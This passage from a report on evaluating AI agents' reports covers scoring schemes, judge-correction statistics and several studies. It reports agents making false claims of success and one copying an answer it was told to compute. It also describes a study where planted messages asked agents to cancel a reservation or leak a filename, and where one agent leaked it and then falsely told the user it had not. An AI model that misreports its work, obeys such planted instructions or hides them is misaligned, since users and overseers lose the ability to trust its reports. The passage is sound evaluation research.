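But merging the scores for truth and support can hide whether the report is true, which matters most to the supervisor. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for each and averages them. A lucky guess and a well-founded error then both score 0.5, even though the manager's backups work after the lucky guess and her disk is still full after the error. The developer also needs to respond differently, since the guessing agent needs to investigate more, while the other agent was misled by a faulty error message.

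*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether an agent succeeded, whether the result it claimed occurred, and whether information it had acquired supported that result. A single pass-or-fail mark can also be too coarse to rank agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), Dong, Zhan and Hu looked at the ten best agents on a test with contest scores. The scores separated the agents, but grading them against the median human produced a tie. Dong and colleagues propose a finer score but still report cost separately.

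The best compromise is to publish the separate marks and, where someone needs a single number, calculate it with a formula chosen in advance for that purpose. The formula should exclude the supervisor's verdict, because that measures how well the supervisor judged. If the verdict counted, the agent could gain marks by being persuasive.

### How many recorded successes hold up

Another way to combine marks is to require a result to pass every check, so that a good mark on one can't make up for a bad mark on another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* does this for tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that programs grade. A recorded success counts as trusted only if it clears four checks:

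1. The task's own grader, run again on the saved work, confirms the success.
2. The agent's log shows that it computed the answer or took it from a permitted source.
3. The agent did not make a serious false claim of success.
4. The result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) when the agent does the task five more times.

The third check begins with a program that looks for a claim of success in the agent's closing message and compares it with the re-run grade. If the agent claimed success, the claim is confirmed false when the grader reproduced a real failure, and unconfirmed when nobody could re-run the grader. Every other case gets a zero, including those where the agent admitted failure or made no claim, so a zero means only that the program found no false claim.

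On the 97 tasks with a working grader, confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements, typically saying that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures fell short. The researchers didn't establish what the agents knew, so a false claim may not have been a deliberate lie.

Across 50 tasks and five models, the benchmark had recorded 84 successes, of which 19 (22.6%) passed all four checks. Re-running the graders left 50 of the 84, and requiring stable results reduced that to 34. The other two checks, which rely partly on a model judge, removed 15 more.

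One of the rejected successes came from GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task about genetic variants. The grader confirmed the answer, and the agent's claim of success was accurate. But the task required the agent to compute the answer, and the agent had copied it from the instructions, which happened to include it. When the agent repeated the task five times, it succeeded three times. Its claim of success was therefore poor evidence that it could do the task.

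The 22.6% figure includes undecided cases as failures. Nobody could re-run the grader for ten of the 84 successes, so those ten automatically failed the first check. Without them, the figure is 19 out of 74, or 25.7%. If all ten had passed every check, it would be 29 out of 84, or 34.5%. So the study confirmed 19 successes, but it did not show that the other 65 were undeserved.

The stability check is also uncertain. In one set of repeats, Sonnet's results changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks, and in another on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87. The main reason for rejection also varies between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 recorded successes (42.2%) passed all four checks, and unstable results were the main reason for rejecting the rest.

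### Scoring stated confidence

An agent that isn't sure of a claim can attach a probability to it. The Brier rule scores that probability by its squared error. If the agent states probability *q*, its loss is (1 − *q*)² when the claim is true and *q*² when it is false, and lower is better.

Suppose the backup agent's evidence warrants 60% confidence that the change caused the failure, meaning that the change is to blame in 60% of cases with the same evidence. If the agent claims 95%, its expected loss is

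0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625.

If it claims 60%, its expected loss is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

In general, if the evidence warrants probability *r*, the expected loss is

(*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is the penalty for misstating the evidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *r*. The second term depends on how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. Here it is 0.24, and the agent can reduce it only by investigating. If the agent reads an error message that identifies the cause, it can honestly assign nearly 100% probability to the right explanation, and its loss falls almost to zero. The rule therefore rewards the agent both for reporting honestly and for gathering better evidence.

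If the loss were the distance between *q* and the truth, without squaring, it would reward exaggeration. An agent whose evidence makes a claim 60% likely to be true would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% but only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

A single report can't show whether an agent exaggerates. In version A, the agent that claims 95% loses 0.0025 and the agent that claims 60% loses 0.16, so the exaggeration looks better. The order reverses in version B, where the losses are 0.9025 and 0.36. The evaluator needs many cases for the averages to approach 0.3625 and 0.24. Every agent must also answer the same questions, because otherwise an agent could lower its loss by commenting only on obvious things.

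The Brier rule can't score a report that contains no probability. The agent that wrote "after the 18:40 change" didn't state one, such as 95% or 60%. Asking the agent for a number afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it could answer 60% even if its report had left the manager 90% sure.

The evaluator can instead score the belief the report produces. With the figures used earlier, the manager would be 60% confident in the cause after a neutral account and 90% confident after the agent's report. Her expected loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.33 at 90%. The difference, 0.09, is the square of *L* (0.3). Whenever the neutral account leaves the reader with exactly the confidence the evidence warrants, a leading report increases her expected loss by *L*².

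### Omissions, warnings and vague reports

To score omissions as well as false claims, the evaluator needs a list of the facts a good report should include, and the list must be fixed before the agent starts. Without one, a critic could always find something that a report left out.

For each fact missing from the report, the evaluator should check whether the agent had seen it. In version B, the report doesn't mention that the disk was full, but the agent never looked at the disk, so this is a fault in its investigation. The report also doesn't mention that the agent hadn't opened the error message. The report is at fault for that omission because the agent's log shows the message was unopened.

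Warnings need two scores, because an agent can fail by missing a problem or by raising a false alarm. Suppose a backup fails on 10 nights out of 1,000. An agent that never warns is right on 99% of nights. A second agent catches nine of the failures and raises 20 false alarms, so it is right on 97.9% of nights. The first agent has higher overall accuracy, but the separate rates show that it misses every failure, while the second misses one in ten and raises a false alarm on about 2% of the good nights.

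*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, wrongly counted empty responses as successes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that an agent that does nothing gets credit for 38% of the test's airline tasks.

If someone has to combine misses and false alarms into one score, they should weight each by how much it harms the supervisor. Suppose a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a miss gets nine penalty points and a false alarm gets one. Over the 1,000 nights, the silent agent then gets 90 points and the other agent 29. With these weights, an agent should warn whenever it estimates the chance of a failure at more than 10%, so a well-behaved agent will raise many false alarms. It should also give the probability, so that the manager doesn't mistake a 10% risk for a confirmed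 failure.

In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) used separate measures for how often agents notify their users and whether the notices are accurate. Four models looked up facts on a simulated message board, such as whether a reservation was still active. The researchers had planted a message to another AI on most of the pages the models needed. Some messages were harmless, and others asked for something the user had not allowed, such as cancelling the reservation and hiding the cancellation. Half of the messages were in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In half of the sessions, the user also asked the agent to mention any messages addressed to other AI agents. A program detected the agents' notices from their wording.

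| Message on the page | Notices when the user hadn't asked | Notices when the user had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain text | 2 of 128 | 116 of 128 |
| Harmful, plain text | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| Harmless, ROT13 | 2 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| Harmful, ROT13 | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| None | 0 of 128 | 7 of 128 |

The last row tests accuracy. Without it, an agent that always claimed to have found a message would get a perfect score. But the seven notices may not all be false alarms by the agents, because the program may have misread some outputs. The program also used a broader rule, which flagged 11 sessions without a message. Two model judges both examined ten flagged outputs from such sessions, and they did not agree that any of them was a notice.

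Unfinished sessions added to the uncertainty, because filters stopped many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sessions with ROT13 messages. Asking for notices raised its count for harmful ROT13 messages from 0 to 4 out of 32, an increase of 12.5 percentage points. Depending on what the unfinished sessions would have shown, the true effect could range from a fall of 59 points to a rise of 100.

Silence is also hard to interpret, because an agent may have failed to decode a message or may have decoded it and thought it irrelevant. Guey and colleagues looked for agents whose private notes showed that they had understood a harmful message before they answered. Under the ordinary note-taking instructions, they verified 11 cases in which such an agent didn't tell the user about the message. All 11 involved plain-text messages. In one, Gemini 3 Flash noted that the message asked another AI to publish the user's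 private filename, and that it would not comply. It then gave the user the correct answer without mentioning the request, and its notes don't show why. Guey and colleagues don't count silence about a harmless message as a failure unless the user has asked for notices.

A different agent, Qwen 3.5, published the filename and then told the user it had kept the name confidential. An evaluator should mark that claim as false even though the agent answered the user's original question correctly.

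A report can also be too vague to be wrong. Suppose the backup agent writes, "Configuration or environmental factors may have contributed to the issue." That statement would fit almost any failure. The evaluator should give it a separate label, such as "not checkable", and no credit. Marking it true would reward vagueness, and marking it undecided would suggest that the record was inadequate.

We can again test the report by its effect on the reader's beliefs. If the manager gives the change a 60% chance of being the cause both before and after reading the report, the report hasn't helped her and her expected loss is still 0.24. An honest hedge can be much more useful. If the agent writes, "The error message rules out the folder name, but I can't tell whether the disk was full or broken," the agent admits uncertainty but still tells her to leave the 18:40 change alone.

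### Correcting many verdicts with a few records

Sealed records take work, so an evaluator will usually have them for only a few reports, while supervisors may give verdicts on thousands. The few can still correct the overall result, because they supply estimates of *s*, the share of correct reports that the supervisor accepts, and *f*, her false endorsement rate. Her overall endorsement rate *a* then gives the agent's accuracy through the equation introduced earlier:

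*p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The correction estimates how many reports are correct but not which ones, so the manager can't use it to decide whether to believe the report about her backup.

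For the persuasive agent described earlier, *a* = 0.86, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.80, so *p* = 0.06/0.15 = 0.40.

The estimate is very sensitive to small errors. If the evaluator had measured *f* as 0.78, the estimate would be 0.08/0.17, or 0.47. Changing *f* by two points changes the estimate by seven because the formula divides by *s* − *f*, which is small when the supervisor accepts correct and incorrect reports at similar rates.

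Suppose the evaluator has sealed records for 200 random reports by this agent, of which 80 are correct, and an unlimited number of the supervisor's verdicts on other reports. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 71% for the agent's accuracy. The evaluator could get a much narrower interval, 33% to 47%, by ignoring the supervisor's verdicts and counting the correct reports among the 200.

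Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than this direct count. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, it has to be right on at least 85% of each, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven model judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The evaluator also has to measure *s* and *f* again for each agent. The plain agent in the earlier example had *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6. Using those rates for the persuasive agent would give an estimated accuracy of (0.86 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6), or 87%, more than double its real accuracy. The evaluator has to repeat the measurements when a developer retrains an agent, because training for approval sharply raised false endorsement rates in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

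*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real models. Two model judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen 2.5's. For one judge, *s* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both models, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen 2.5 according to one judge and 22 points less according to the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The raw verdicts also wrongly favoured Qwen 2.5, but by less, about 13 and 12 points.

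Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use. For one judge, the interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report *s* − *f* for each model with a confidence interval, and to make weaker claims when *s* − *f* is low or differs between models.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data, uses the same material more safely. It starts from the share of correct reports in the sealed sample and uses the other verdicts only to adjust it. Let *p*ₛ be that share, *a*ₛ the supervisor's endorsement rate in the sealed sample, and *a* her endorsement rate on the other reports. Then

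*p* = *p*ₛ + λ(*a* − *a*ₛ).

The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose 38% of the sealed reports are correct, and the supervisor accepts 84% of all the sealed reports and 86% of the others. The sealed sample seems to contain slightly too many reports of the kind she rejects, so the method adds the 2-point difference and raises the estimated share of correct reports to 40%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verdicts are biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the sealed sample alone. If the verdicts are nearly worthless, the best λ is close to zero, so they have little effect on the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions under which such methods are more precise than the correction formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge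 Evaluation*.

The table compares the methods for an agent with 40% accuracy, given 200 randomly chosen sealed reports and an unlimited number of other verdicts. Both supervisors accept 95% of correct reports. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Method | Supervisor accepts 80% of incorrect reports | Supervisor accepts 10% of incorrect reports |
|---|---|---|
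| Sealed sample alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Correction formula | ±31.3 | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±7.4 | ±3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±6.6 | ±3.7 |

Adding thousands of the supervisor's verdicts to the 200 sealed records cuts the margin of error nearly in half for the better supervisor, but barely reduces it for the easily misled one.

Prediction-powered inference can misestimate an agent's accuracy when the sealed records come from planted tests and the agent's accuracy in those tests differs from its accuracy in ordinary work. Suppose half of an agent's reports are correct in the tests, compared with 80% in ordinary work, and the better supervisor judges both. She accepts 52.5% of the test reports and 78% of the ordinary ones. With λ = 1, the method estimates the agent's ordinary accuracy at 75.5%, while the correction formula gives the correct figure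 of 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

The correction formula is right here only because *s* and *f* are the same in the tests as in ordinary work. They would differ if supervisors read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The safest approach is to draw the sealed sample at random from the agent's ordinary reports, wherever someone can still establish the facts.
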